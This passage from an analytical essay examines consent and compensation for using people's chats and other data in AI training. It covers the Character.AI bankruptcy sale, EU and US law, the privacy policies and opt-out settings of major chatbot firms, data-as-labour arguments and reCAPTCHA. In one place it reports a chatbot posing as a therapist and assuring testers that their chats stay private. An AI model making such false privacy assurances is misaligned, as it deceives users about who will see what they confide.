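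On 2 December the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid of over $32 million covers the brand, the apps and the AI models, and users' information moves with them. The company revealed that the investment firm Octave Advisors is behind the buyer only after the judge made disclosure a condition of the auction. Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. The court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them around the end of the month.

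Character.AI argues that its privacy policy already allows it to transfer user chats, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a summary of press reports. A Justice Department official, 39 states and Washington, D.C., asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on the sale. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. Under US bankruptcy law, the main question is whether the sale fits the company's privacy policy. That test concerns consent in the institutional sense and doesn't settle what users had understood.

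When a doctor retires and sells the practice, the records usually go to the new doctor, because patients want their care to continue. Character.AI makes a similar case for transferring its users' data, saying that existing users will keep their characters and chat histories. A user who wants that has little reason to object to a new owner running the same service under the same rules. But a patient can move to another practice, and professional duties bind the new doctor. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the standard sale contract for bidders left out all nine conditions the attorneys general had asked for. The court could still add some of them when it approves the sale.

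Some users may also have been misled about who would see their chats. When two consumer groups tested the service, a chatbot posing as a therapist told them that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). The test doesn't show how many real users were told this. If a user was told this and believed it, the company can't fairly rely on a policy clause that contradicted what its own chatbot said.

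The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s, which deals with their stored chats but may not deal with training. If the company trained its models on minors' conversations, the new owner will still get what the models learned from them. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models and whether it had a legal right to the data. The announcement mentions only the accounts of under-18 users, so chats that people wrote at 16 may well be transferred if those people are now adults.

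When a service is sold, a reasonable test for adults' consent is whether the new owner uses their data for the same purpose as the old one. Running the service is probably within what users agreed to. To train a new model on their chats for another business, the owner would need to ask again, and users should be able to delete their history before the sale closes. Many people with old accounts would never answer, which might make the data worth less to the buyer and the creditors. The company may dislike the rule for that reason, but users did not lend it money and should not have to give up control of their data to help repay its creditors.

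### European rules in late 2026

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts some of these ideas into law. A company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data. Consent is one, and it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so a pre-ticked box doesn't count. People can withdraw it at any time. A separate principle, *purpose limitation*, requires a company to collect data for stated purposes and not use it later in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the company has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for people, and any safeguards. Training a photo album's own search feature on the photos in it might be compatible, but selling the police a face recognition system trained on those photos almost certainly would not be.

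Most AI developers in Europe rely on legitimate interest instead of consent. They must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that people's interests do not outweigh theirs. Weighing those interests includes considering what people reasonably expect. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to web scraping in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). According to the law firm Slaughter and May, in *Caught in the web*, the guidelines effectively rule out consent as a basis for scraping. This makes sense because a developer that copies millions of pages has no practical way to ask everyone on them. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* adds that good practice includes letting people opt out even before collection begins. The final guidelines are not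 due before the end of 2026.

The law may soon change in the companies' favour. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing legitimate interest for AI into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The member states deleted the idea from their draft of May 2026 (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026), but on 21 October they agreed a negotiating position that includes it as Article 88 bis.

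People disagree about how much the new article would change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that many developers already rely on legitimate interest, a legal basis that lawyers dispute, and that companies would still have to balance their interests against people's. Everyone would have a right to object. The article's exception for sensitive data, such as health information, would not let companies gather it deliberately, and they would have to delete any they found or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the change a "digital expropriation". It argues that the law would in effect presume that companies' interests outweigh people's, that it would reach chats written decades ago and people who had never been customers, and that its safeguards mostly repeat existing rights.

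Both accounts can be partly right. The balancing test still formally applies, but a regulator may find it harder to rule against a company when the law names AI training as a legitimate interest. Neither account makes the training consensual, and objecting after a model has learned from your data is only partly effective. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) points out that the EDPB accepts that models can't easily unlearn. Anyone who asks for consent should therefore tell people that withdrawing it may stop future training without undoing past training.

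The article is not yet law. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reported in October that the European Parliament's political groups were still far apart. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which the three institutions have to negotiate a common text.

Even the strict version of the GDPR would do little for a player who objects to military use, because it protects only personal data. The EDPB accepted in a 2024 opinion that a model can be anonymous if nobody could realistically extract personal data from it, and a positioning model that recognises buildings might well qualify. The GDPR could stop a company from training on a player's footage without a lawful basis, but it doesn't apply to the use of a lawfully trained anonymous model, so it doesn't restrict which army can buy one.

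## What companies tell users about training

A company that trains models on chats could tell its users that it stores their conversations and trains on them, and who will be able to use the finished models. Someone who asks an assistant about a rash may not mind the company keeping the question for 18 months or training a model on it, but may object if the company sells that model to a defence ministry.

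The main chatbot companies all disclose that they store chats. Most also disclose that they train on them, though often only in a help page or a settings menu. They don't disclose where the models end up. On the pages that explain the training setting, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft say training makes their products better or safer, and none of them mentions military customers.

All five providers that the legal scholar Théodore Christakis examined in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* make some version of a commitment not to sell users' data. That commitment covers only the conversations, so a company can keep it and still sell access to a model trained on them, as Niantic Spatial can sell access to a model trained on players' scans.

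### Six companies' privacy policies

*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University (2025), is the most detailed study of what chatbot companies disclose. It covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market.

The researchers based their analysis on the California Consumer Privacy Act, the broadest privacy law in the United States. It requires a company to list the kinds of personal data it has collected in the past 12 months, the source and purpose of each, and the third parties that receive any of it. The researchers drew categories from the act's principles, took a few more from the GDPR, and added their own for practices that older laws don't cover, such as using chats as training data. They then read 28 documents by hand, as they stood in May 2025,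 and marked which passages fell under which category. A second team member checked each person's work.

Finding the documents was difficult. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy and followed its links, then opened new accounts to see what a new user would see. In nearly every case, a secondary page described practices that the main policy left out. For OpenAI, they had to read six documents.

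All six companies studied appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies do not mention AI training. It comes from a notice in Amazon's Nova chatbot, which says the company may use people's interactions to improve "our services, including AI models". Business customers' data is usually excluded unless they opt in, while most consumers have to seek out that protection themselves.

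King and colleagues judged that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely. Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chose another period, but it kept for three years those that human reviewers had seen. Meta committed only to keeping information as long as it needed it.

The researchers also reported that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats, but this count is less solid. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did so because these companies let teenagers open accounts and did not mention treating them differently. However, the researchers' own summary table lists Amazon as not allowing accounts for minors. Microsoft collected teenagers' data but excluded it from training, and Anthropic did not accept users under 18, though it did not check their ages.

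Sensitive data is harder to protect in a chat than in a form. A form might record that a person has HIV, whereas a chat might also reveal that they got it from injecting drugs. Only Microsoft told users that it removes details such as names, phone numbers and sensitive personal data before training on chats. Other companies may do the same without disclosing it.

### What a policy cannot show

King and colleagues assume that companies train on chats unless they explicitly rule it out, so they read "may" as "does". That is a sensible assumption for someone deciding what to type, but a company might reserve a right it never uses, or use it for only some products. A policy also can't show how many chats go into a model or how well the filtering works. For that, outsiders need other evidence, such as OpenAI's admission that it trained GPT-4o on thumbs ratings.

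A company can also break its own policy, as the dating site OkCupid did with its users' photos, or change it, as Microsoft did. In December 2025 Microsoft told Copilot users that, whatever their privacy settings, "we do not train our Copilot generative models on your uploaded files". By August 2026 it said it trained on uploaded images and files, after removing identifying details and blurring faces, unless the user had opted out.

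Microsoft has also changed its position on Europe. It promised in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* not to train on consumer data from the European Economic Area "until further notice". It now excludes only Brazil, China (apart from Hong Kong), Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam. This suggests that training on Europeans' chats has begun, although the list does not confirm it.

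### Anthropic's change in 2025

Until September 2025 Anthropic, unlike the other five companies, trained Claude on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly agreed. On 28 August it announced new terms for people on its Free, Pro and Max plans, including those who write software with Claude Code, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

Existing users saw a pop-up and could put off the decision until 28 September, a deadline Anthropic later moved to 8 October. After that, they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. The change applied only to new chats and old ones the user resumed. Anthropic would keep the data for up to five years if the user allowed training, and for 30 days otherwise. It promised to filter or obscure sensitive data and not to use deleted chats in future training.

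Anthropic described its change to training on users' chats as giving them a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are partly right. Existing users had to get past a screen about the change to keep using Claude, which is more than GitHub required when it changed Copilot's default. But according to a news report carried by TechYes, the pop-up had a big black "Accept" button for the new terms, with the training option in smaller print below. Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* noted that new users see the option already switched on at sign-up. A person can therefore agree to training by accepting the terms quickly, and Anthropic can't tell that person from one who thought about it.

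Anthropic said that training on consumers' chats would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations, and would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. The second benefit matters more for dual use, because coding skill carries over to breaking into computers. The announcement mentions Claude for Government once, in a list of services whose customers the change does not affect. Anthropic therefore won't train on a government's chats under these terms, but it did not say in the announcement whether the models it provides to governments will be trained on consumers' chats.

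### What the settings do

By the second half of 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot all let users turn off most training on their chats. The table is based on the companies' help pages (OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, and pages by Google and Microsoft).

| Assistant | Default for consumers | What switching off costs the user | What the company may still train on |
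|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | Nothing; chat history stays | Whole conversations the user rates; sessions in the Daybreak security programme |
| Gemini | On for adults | Future chats are not saved to history, and Gmail, Maps, Photos and other apps disconnect | Feedback, with up to 24 hours of recent chats |
| Claude | On unless changed at sign-up | Nothing; chat history stays | Whole conversations the user rates; chats flagged by safety filters |
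| Copilot | On for signed-in adults in most countries | Nothing; personalisation can stay on | No exceptions listed for conversations |

Gemini's Keep Activity setting controls both whether Google saves a person's chats and whether it trains on them. Someone in the middle of a long project or illness therefore has to give up their saved chats to stop the training. Christakis argues that this pushes people to leave the setting on even if they would prefer not to contribute. The other three companies separate history from training, so the technology doesn't require the link, though Google could reply that one setting is easier to understand than two.

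Google is also more candid than its competitors about human review. The Gemini app warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* called the message unusually explicit.

The exception for ratings is easy to trigger by accident. Suppose a man has switched off training in ChatGPT, asks about his medication, and clicks thumbs-down because the dose looks wrong. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may then train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule, under which the company stores the conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's email address. Both rules are on help pages, which few people check before rating a response. Christakis recommends that a rating never override an opt-out.

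The safety exceptions are easier to defend. If people who misuse Claude could opt out of training the filters that catch them, the filters would be trained mostly on data from people who don't misuse it. OpenAI's exception for Daybreak, a programme for people doing sensitive security work, is similarly meant to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. However, OpenAI reserves the right to use these sessions to improve "our models", which isn't limited to safeguards. So the users whose work is most obviously dual-use cannot fully opt out.

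The training settings also differ in whether they cover past chats. When a Claude user turns training off, Anthropic excludes the chats it has already stored from future training runs, but not from runs already under way. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft promise only to leave out new conversations. OpenAI and Google do not train their models on temporary chats in ChatGPT and Gemini, and Anthropic does not train its models on incognito chats in Claude.

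Meta's users have had less control. King and colleagues found no clear way for American users to opt out. Fortune (2025) reported that from 27 May 2025, Meta would train on public posts and chatbot conversations in Europe unless people opted out, but not on private WhatsApp conversations. In March 2026 Meta amended its announcement, *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), to clarify that it may train on messages people choose to share with its AI features. These could include a friend's message that someone shares to get help with a reply, even though the friend did not choose to share it.

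### What users notice and choose

An opt-out setting protects only people who know about it, and most apparently don't. Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. About a third used a chatbot at least once a week, and most of these regular users did not know that companies could train models on their data, or that they could opt out.

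Other surveys suggest that people's views about their chats don't match what companies do. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, cited by Christakis, 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health information. Yet in a Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 American consumers, 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. The surveys had different samples and questions, so they don't prove that the same people hold both views, but they make it hard to argue that people who confide in chatbots have accepted whatever happens to their information afterward.

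Putting more into the terms would not help much. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 university students sign up for a fictitious social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. The terms of service let the company share data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child, but 98% of the students missed these clauses. If a company disclosed military customers in its terms, almost no users would notice.

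The design of the screen also changes what people choose. Nouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested cookie banners on 40 people and found that removing the "reject" button from the first page raised consent by more than 20 percentage points. The sample was small, and less is at stake in a decision about cookies than in a chat about an illness. But the effect is large, and the design of a training switch would probably influence people's choices too.

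Wording may matter as well. OpenAI calls its switch for training on chats "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues think the name makes users feel guilty by making a refusal look selfish. That may be a little harsh, since training on chats probably does improve the model for other people. A fairer complaint is that "everyone" includes customers whom users are unlikely to have in mind.

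Outsiders rarely learn what people choose when a company asks them directly, though they did with the Ever app's pop-up. Chatbot companies presumably know how many users have switched training off. If they published that figure with a screenshot of the screen where users make that choice, outsiders could judge how much those choices mean.

### Training-data summaries

The European Union's AI Act is one of two recent laws that require companies to describe their training data to the public. Since August 2025 it has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template from the European Commission. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. A developer must state whether it trained on users' interactions with the model or with its other products, and describe those products in general terms. It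 must also give the rough size of the data and list the websites it scraped most heavily.

California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI offered to people in the state. Developers must post a summary that includes the sources or owners of their datasets, the approximate number of data points, when the data was collected, and whether it contains personal information. King and colleagues expected the law to have little effect because it asks only for high-level summaries and is hard to enforce.

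These summaries could still tell users more than companies have volunteered. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford CRFM project that scores developers on what they disclose, asks each one for its five largest sources of usage data. Its December 2025 *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI, which makes Grok, a zero on that question because the index found only general policy language about the content users may provide. The European template at least requires a company to answer yes or no on whether it trained on usage data.

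But neither law requires a developer to reveal what share of the training data came from users, and neither covers where the model goes. California also exempts systems built for national security or defence if only the federal government can use them. Pokémon Go players would probably get nothing from either law, because a model that works out a camera's position is unlikely to count as general-purpose or generative AI. The laws are mainly useful to journalists, researchers and copyright owners, who have time to compare companies' summaries.

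### Opt-out or asking first

The best argument for an opt-out default is that training on real use makes models better, and few people would switch it on themselves. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over their data, accepts in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that tools tend to become more accurate and useful with more training data. Volunteers might also be unrepresentative. Microsoft argues that more varied conversations help its models serve different languages and regions, and if only English-speaking enthusiasts agreed to training, everyone else might get a worse assistant. Anyone who objects can opt out in under a minute.

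King and colleagues want policymakers to require companies to ask users before training on their data. They point out that most people never change a default, particularly one whose effects they can't see. Defenders of the opt-out rely on the same fact when they warn that few people would opt in. But if most people keep whatever setting they are given, the number who leave training on is weak evidence of how many approve of it. A company that chooses the default because people won't change it can't also treat the result as their decision.

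Companies also probably don't need chats from nearly all their users. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025, and if only 1% of them had agreed to training, OpenAI would have had chats from 7 million people. It would have had to correct for differences between volunteers and other users, perhaps by asking again in languages with too few volunteers. Still, Anthropic built competitive models while asking users first, which suggests that the practice is feasible. It later stopped, which suggests that the extra data was worth having.

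Companies also choose to ask first in some cases. OpenAI does not train on its business customers' data unless they opt in. Google does not train on Gemini users' audio, video or screen recordings unless they turn on a separate setting. For European users, Google gives consent as its legal basis for using the recordings and its legitimate interests as the basis for using typed chats. A typed message about a marriage can be as private as a recorded one, so it is hard to justify the distinction by sensitivity.

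Asking first has drawbacks too. If every app interrupts people with questions, they will learn to click whatever makes the question go away, as many already do with cookie banners. Christakis proposes concentrating protection where people confide most, by having companies offer a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health. It would have no training, no advertising, quick deletion and little human access, but would still remember earlier conversations in that mode. This would help a person with a new diagnosis but not a programmer whose bug fixes teach a model to find security flaws, because no one would think to seal her chats.

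For ordinary chats, a better arrangement is a single screen with two equally prominent buttons, neither of them preselected. Anthropic's pop-up came close, since existing users eventually had to choose, but it preselected a setting. Choosing without one would have taken them no longer. The same screen could include one sentence about where the models go, such as "We also sell models trained on chats to governments, including armed forces." Companies can't list every future customer, but they know whether they have signed a defence contract. A company that leaves out such a sentence keeps the data of some users who would have refused if they had read it.

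## What users are owed for their contribution

Suppose a company shows its users a fair consent screen for AI training, with two equal buttons and a sentence about its defence customers, and a programmer reads it and clicks yes. She has agreed to the training, but she may still think the company owes her something, since it will earn money from a product she helped improve.

### What a company could give back

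Users most often receive the service itself in return for their contribution. This exchange is usually unstated. Gmail is free, for example, and users may assume that they give their data in return. Some projects make the exchange explicit, such as WildChat, which gave people free access to ChatGPT models in return for their chat logs.

Free access can't be what paying subscribers get in return for their data. Anthropic's 2025 terms let it train on the chats of its Pro and Max subscribers as well as its free users, so a subscriber who leaves the training setting on gives the company both money and data. Training probably makes the product better, but subscribers who switched it off get the better model too, so it is hard to call the improvement a return for contributing.

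A company could also pay, through a fee, a royalty or a discount for subscribers who allow training.

A company could also give contributors a say in how it uses their data. A photo app might let a user allow training for album search but not for products sold to the police. Alternatively, contributors could share control by electing or joining an organisation that negotiates for all of them. Each member would have only one vote and could not keep her own photos out of a police product if the others allowed it, but the organisation may win terms that the company would never discuss with one person.

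### The argument that data is labour

Most of the debate has been about payment. The technologist Jaron Lanier proposed in 2013 that people should earn money from what they post online, and the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl later argued that companies should treat users' data as labour. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People who use online services produce data that companies need for valuable products.
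2. Producing something valuable for a company is labour.
3. A company that profits from people's labour owes them fair pay.
4. Access to the service is not fair pay.
5. So companies owe their users more than access to the service.

Companies need data from users as a group, but they don't need any one user's data. Suppose that training on the chats of 100 million people earns a company an extra $1 billion, or an average of $10 per person. If one person leaves, the company still earns about $1 billion. Employers in a competitive market tend to pay a worker about what that worker adds, and a single user adds close to nothing. A user who thinks she deserves $10 can't get it by threatening to leave, and she needs a reason to base payment on the average instead.

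It is doubtful that producing something valuable is always labour. In *Is Data Labor?* (2024), the business ethicist Julian Jonker tests this idea against what people ordinarily count as work. Joti, an investment analyst, is practising a manoeuvre in the video game Call of Duty to relax when her spouse calls her to dinner. She can't excuse herself by saying she is busy, but Johan, who plays professionally and is practising the same manoeuvre, can. Jonker concludes that people call an activity work when they give it a certain priority and think it deserves recognition and pay. A professor who types keywords into a search engine is working for her university, but few people would say she is working for the search engine.

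Jonker does not treat this as a refutation. People have been slow to recognise housework and caring for relatives as work, so their intuitions may be wrong again. Some contributions are also closer to work than others, since walking around a statue to film it for Niantic takes effort that undoing an edit doesn't.

Unpaid labour is not always unfair, either. Volunteers use a Google tool to check the labels on pictures. On the help page *I'm not sure about the answer. What should I do?*, Google tells them that they will not get paid because "this is a community effort", and it also explains that their answers help to train its machine-learning models. Volunteers who read this and carry on have no grounds to complain about not being paid. The case for pay is therefore stronger when people did not know they were doing the work or had no real choice about it.

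Whether access to the service is fair compensation depends on the user. Someone who talks to a free assistant for two hours a day almost certainly gets more out of it than the company gets from her chats, whereas a subscriber has already paid for her access. The argument therefore supports some users' claims to payment, but it doesn't show that companies owe everyone a wage.

### What users have in common with workers

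Jonker thinks there is a better reason to compare data with labour. Labour law exists largely because workers are in a weak position when they negotiate with employers, and he finds that users are in a similar position with platforms:

| | Workers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Most people need a steady wage | Nearly everyone online gives up data |
| Refusing | A firm can usually replace a worker more easily than the worker can replace the job | One person's data makes almost no difference to the product |
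| Terms | The contract lets the employer decide much of the work later | The terms let the platform reuse data for purposes it has not yet thought of |

Jonker concludes that governments should borrow from labour law, which helps workers bargain together. Investor protection law relies much more on disclosure, which he thinks would do less for users because many of them could not change the terms even if they understood them perfectly.

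The comparison between users and workers is weakest on what each loses by refusing. A worker who stops working loses her income, but someone who turns off training in ChatGPT keeps the whole service. The comparison fits Gemini better, since people who refuse there lose their saved chats. Even so, ChatGPT's switch lets users refuse but not negotiate, so Jonker is right that they have little bargaining power.

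### Data strikes and data unions

In a data strike, users withhold their data to make a company change its behaviour. They can stop using the service or use it through software that hides what they do. Jonker also discusses researchers' proposals that users feed a company false data or deliberately give good data to a competitor.

A data union would organise such action and negotiate for its members. There has been one in the Netherlands since 2018. Jonker thinks a union could win better terms if it had enough committed members and the law supported it. Members would also need a legal right to have their old data deleted, because a strike achieves little if the company can keep using models trained on it.

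The face recognition experiments suggest roughly how big a strike would have to be. Facebook's model made more than twice as many errors when trained on a tenth of the photos. Google's model was trained on far more photos and had almost stopped improving as more were added. A strike by 90% of contributors might have badly damaged Facebook's model and barely affected Google's. The comparison is rough because Facebook's researchers removed photos but kept all the people, while a strike would remove people.

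ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so a general data strike would probably need nearly all of them. A smaller union might do better if its members had data the company couldn't get elsewhere. They might be speakers of a rare language, for example, or engineers who maintain an unusual kind of industrial software. Striking is also easier than it used to be, because members can switch off training and keep using the product.

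Jonker is less hopeful about the alternatives. If each user owned their data, most would sell it or give it away for access, much as happens now. Breaking up the largest platforms would leave each smaller one with little reason to fear losing a single user. A universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, would remove the need to calculate each person's contribution, but it would not change what companies may do with the data.

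### How reCAPTCHA used people's answers

reCAPTCHA is a good test of these ideas because its users did a definite task and Google made money from some of the answers. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Luis von Ahn, who had helped to invent them, came to regret the time they took. In 2007 Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked, quoted his estimate that people solved 60 million a day at about ten seconds each, which is more than 150,000 hours. He wanted to use that time to digitise old books.

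His team ran scanned pages through two programs that recognise printed text. If the programs read a word differently, or it wasn't in the dictionary, reCAPTCHA showed it to a website visitor next to a word whose correct reading was already known. A visitor who typed the known word correctly got in. The system then treated her reading of the unknown word as probably right and compared it with other people's.

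Each program's reading counted for half a point and each person's for one point, and the system accepted a reading once it had 2.5 points. If one program read a word as "fife", the other read it as "file", and two visitors typed "fife", then "fife" had 2.5 points and went into the book. In *reCAPTCHA* (2008), von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues reported that this method transcribed words with more than 99% accuracy.

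Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and used it for Google Books and, from 2012, also for numbers and signs photographed by Street View. In December 2014 it introduced a version in which most people only tick a box (Google, 2014). If the system can't confirm that a visitor is human, it may give a further test, such as picking out all the photos of cats, which Google described as a "classic Computer Vision problem of image labeling".

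It is less clear how much Google learns from the pictures. They could work like the words, with Google already knowing what some images show and wanting labels for the others, but this is a guess. Google's *reCAPTCHA accepting an invalid response to a challenge* explains that the system may let a visitor through with an answer it has marked wrong, because it also checks for other signs that the visitor is human. By 2020, researchers had built a program that solved the image puzzles 85% of the time, so computers could already do much of the labelling.

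### What the answers were worth

The best-known estimate of what people gave to reCAPTCHA is 819 million hours, worth $6.1 billion. It comes from *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study by Andrew Searles, Renascence Tarafder Prapty and Gene Tsudik at the University of California, Irvine. They timed more than 3,600 people, mostly students, as they created university accounts or recovered passwords. For the older word puzzles they used an average from earlier research. They multiplied these times by 100 million puzzles a day, then by $7.50 an hour, which they took to be the US minimum wage. (It is $7.25.)

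| | Word puzzles (5 years) | Tick-box and image version (9 years) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 183 billion | 329 billion | 512 billion |
| Average time | 9.8 seconds | 3.53 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Hours | 497 million | 322 million | 819 million |
| Value | $3.7 billion | $2.4 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Value per session | 2.0 cents | 0.7 cents | 1.2 cents |

Dividing $6.1 billion by 819 million hours gives about $7.45 an hour, which is the assumed wage after rounding. The total is therefore the price of users' time, not a measure of what Google gained. At that wage, someone who solved a puzzle every day for 14 years would be due about $61.

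The time itself is also uncertain. The figure of 100 million a day comes from a 2010 FAQ about reCAPTCHA, and the researchers applied it to every year up to 2023. They called their estimates lower bounds, but have since conceded that they are not trained in economics.

A bigger problem is that much of this time produced no labels, and websites would have needed some test anyway. Only one of the two words in each word puzzle was unknown, and the researchers estimate that four in five sessions of the newer version involved only a tick-box. Counting half the time for word puzzles and all the time for image puzzles gives about 440 million hours, or $3.3 billion. Even that assumes Google used every image answer.

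The study's other valuations are weaker. The researchers valued the labels at $8.75 billion to $32.3 billion by multiplying 250 billion answers by Google's listed price of $35 to $129 per 1,000 labelled items. But reCAPTCHA needed several people's answers to settle one word, so there were far fewer finished labels than answers. The researchers also valued reCAPTCHA's tracking cookies, the small files that let a company recognise a browser, at $888 billion. They multiplied all 329 billion sessions by $2.70, the average value of a cookie over its whole lifetime, so a person who solved 50 puzzles counted as 50 cookies. Pixel Envy's *ReCAPTCHA and Touch Faith* points out that $888 billion would be nearly half of Google's revenue since it bought reCAPTCHA, and warns that the study's figures are turning into "zombie statistics", repeated in the press without the assumptions behind them.

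### Whether the answers trained Waymo's cars

Many people believe that picking out traffic lights and motorcycles in CAPTCHAs trained the driverless cars of Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, partly because the pictures often look like the view from a driver's seat. When the journalist Mark Healy asked Waymo, it declined to confirm this and said only that it has many ways of labelling images. An engineer at a luxury car brand told him that the theory made sense. Michael Cutter, a computer vision specialist at a farm technology company, was confident that Google used the answers somehow, and suspected that it was checking its own systems against people's judgement. None of the three had seen evidence from inside Google or Waymo.

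In 2021 a Google spokesperson denied that reCAPTCHA answers trained Waymo's cars and said they only improved Google Maps. The same year, according to Pixel Envy, Google promised that it used information from the business version, reCAPTCHA Enterprise, only for that product and general security. The two statements don't quite match, but they may refer to different data. Outsiders can't check either one, but a denial and some engineers' guesses don't prove that Waymo used the answers.

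### Rojas-Lozano v. Google

Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, from Massachusetts, typed two words into reCAPTCHA when she opened a Gmail account in August 2014. She sued Google the following January on behalf of herself and other users. She argued that Google got free labour by hiding that the second word had nothing to do with security, and that it made money from the transcriptions, some of which were for customers such as the *New York Times*.

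The case moved to California because of a clause in Google's terms of service. In February 2016, Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley granted Google's motion to dismiss *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc.* California's consumer protection law required a misleading statement or omission that would matter to a reasonable customer, and Rojas-Lozano had not claimed that she would have refused to type the word if she had known. Courthouse News quoted the judge as agreeing with Google that it "strains credulity" to think users would have refused.

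Rojas-Lozano also had to show that she had lost something, and Corley wrote that "Google's profit is not Plaintiff's damage." Corley thought no reasonable consumer would expect payment for a few seconds of typing, and that the free email account and the improvements to Google Maps and Google Books outweighed any harm. Law professor Eric Goldman's blog reported the ruling under the headline *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs* (2016).

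This seems a reasonable reading of consumer law, but it doesn't settle what Google owed its users morally. Rojas-Lozano would have typed the word anyway, which suggests the secrecy did her little harm, but that doesn't show Google was entitled to keep quiet. A shop may not take donations from customers without asking just because most of them would have agreed. The judge also compared one person's few seconds with the value of an email account, but millions of people met reCAPTCHA on sites such as Ticketmaster and got no account in return.

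Lawmakers can also assign a monetary value to a small contribution. Rojas-Lozano relied on an earlier case in which Facebook had used people's names and pictures in advertisements without paying them. Corley found that case different because a California statute recognises the commercial value of a person's identity, while no statute gives a value to transcribing a word. The Illinois biometric law similarly sets fixed damages for a face scan that may have caused the person no measurable loss.

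### Whether payment would make up for a use someone rejects

Hardly anyone objects to digitising old books, so the reCAPTCHA dispute was about money and honesty. Floris De Hingh, however, worried that his Pokémon Go scans might help the American military. If Niantic had paid him five euros for each scan, that would have been generous compared with 1.2 cents for a reCAPTCHA puzzle, but it probably would not have eased his worry.

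Suppose a tailor sells tents to a shop at a fair price, and the shop resells them to an army whose war she opposes. If the shop told her the tents were for campers, she has a serious complaint. If it said nothing, her complaint is weaker, because sellers don't usually get to choose the final buyer. If it told her that it sold to armies, she has none. The price is the same in all three cases, so the strength of her complaint depends on what the shop told her. A worker who is paid properly to label images, and later discovers that they were for a weapons project, could complain for the same reason.

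People can sell their right to object. A novelist may accept more money for the film rights in return for having no control over the script, and she can't then demand changes. A player could make a similar deal over his scans, but it would bind him only if he understood and accepted unrestricted use in exchange for the money. Without that agreement, the money only pays him for the time he spent filming.

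Payment after the fact can still have value. The money in the Havasupai settlement was an acknowledgment that the tribe's members had been wronged, but they regained control only through the return of their blood samples. Niantic Spatial couldn't give a player back that kind of control just by deleting his scan.

Royalties on every sale might even make things worse for De Hingh, because he would earn money each time an army bought the model. He might well prefer to have nothing. A contributor like him needs a say in who the customers are, or at least the chance to refuse before the company starts selling to a new kind of customer.

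Keeping objectors' data out of military AI would cost a company much more than a few cents per person. Developers often build several products from one base model, so leaving the data out of the final fine-tuning for a defence customer would not be enough if the base model had already learned from it. The company would have to keep the data out of the shared training stages as well, or train a separate model for the armed forces. No single player could persuade Niantic to do that, but a union of players might have while the scanning feature was still running and the company still needed new scans.

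## Whether users have a duty to share or withhold data

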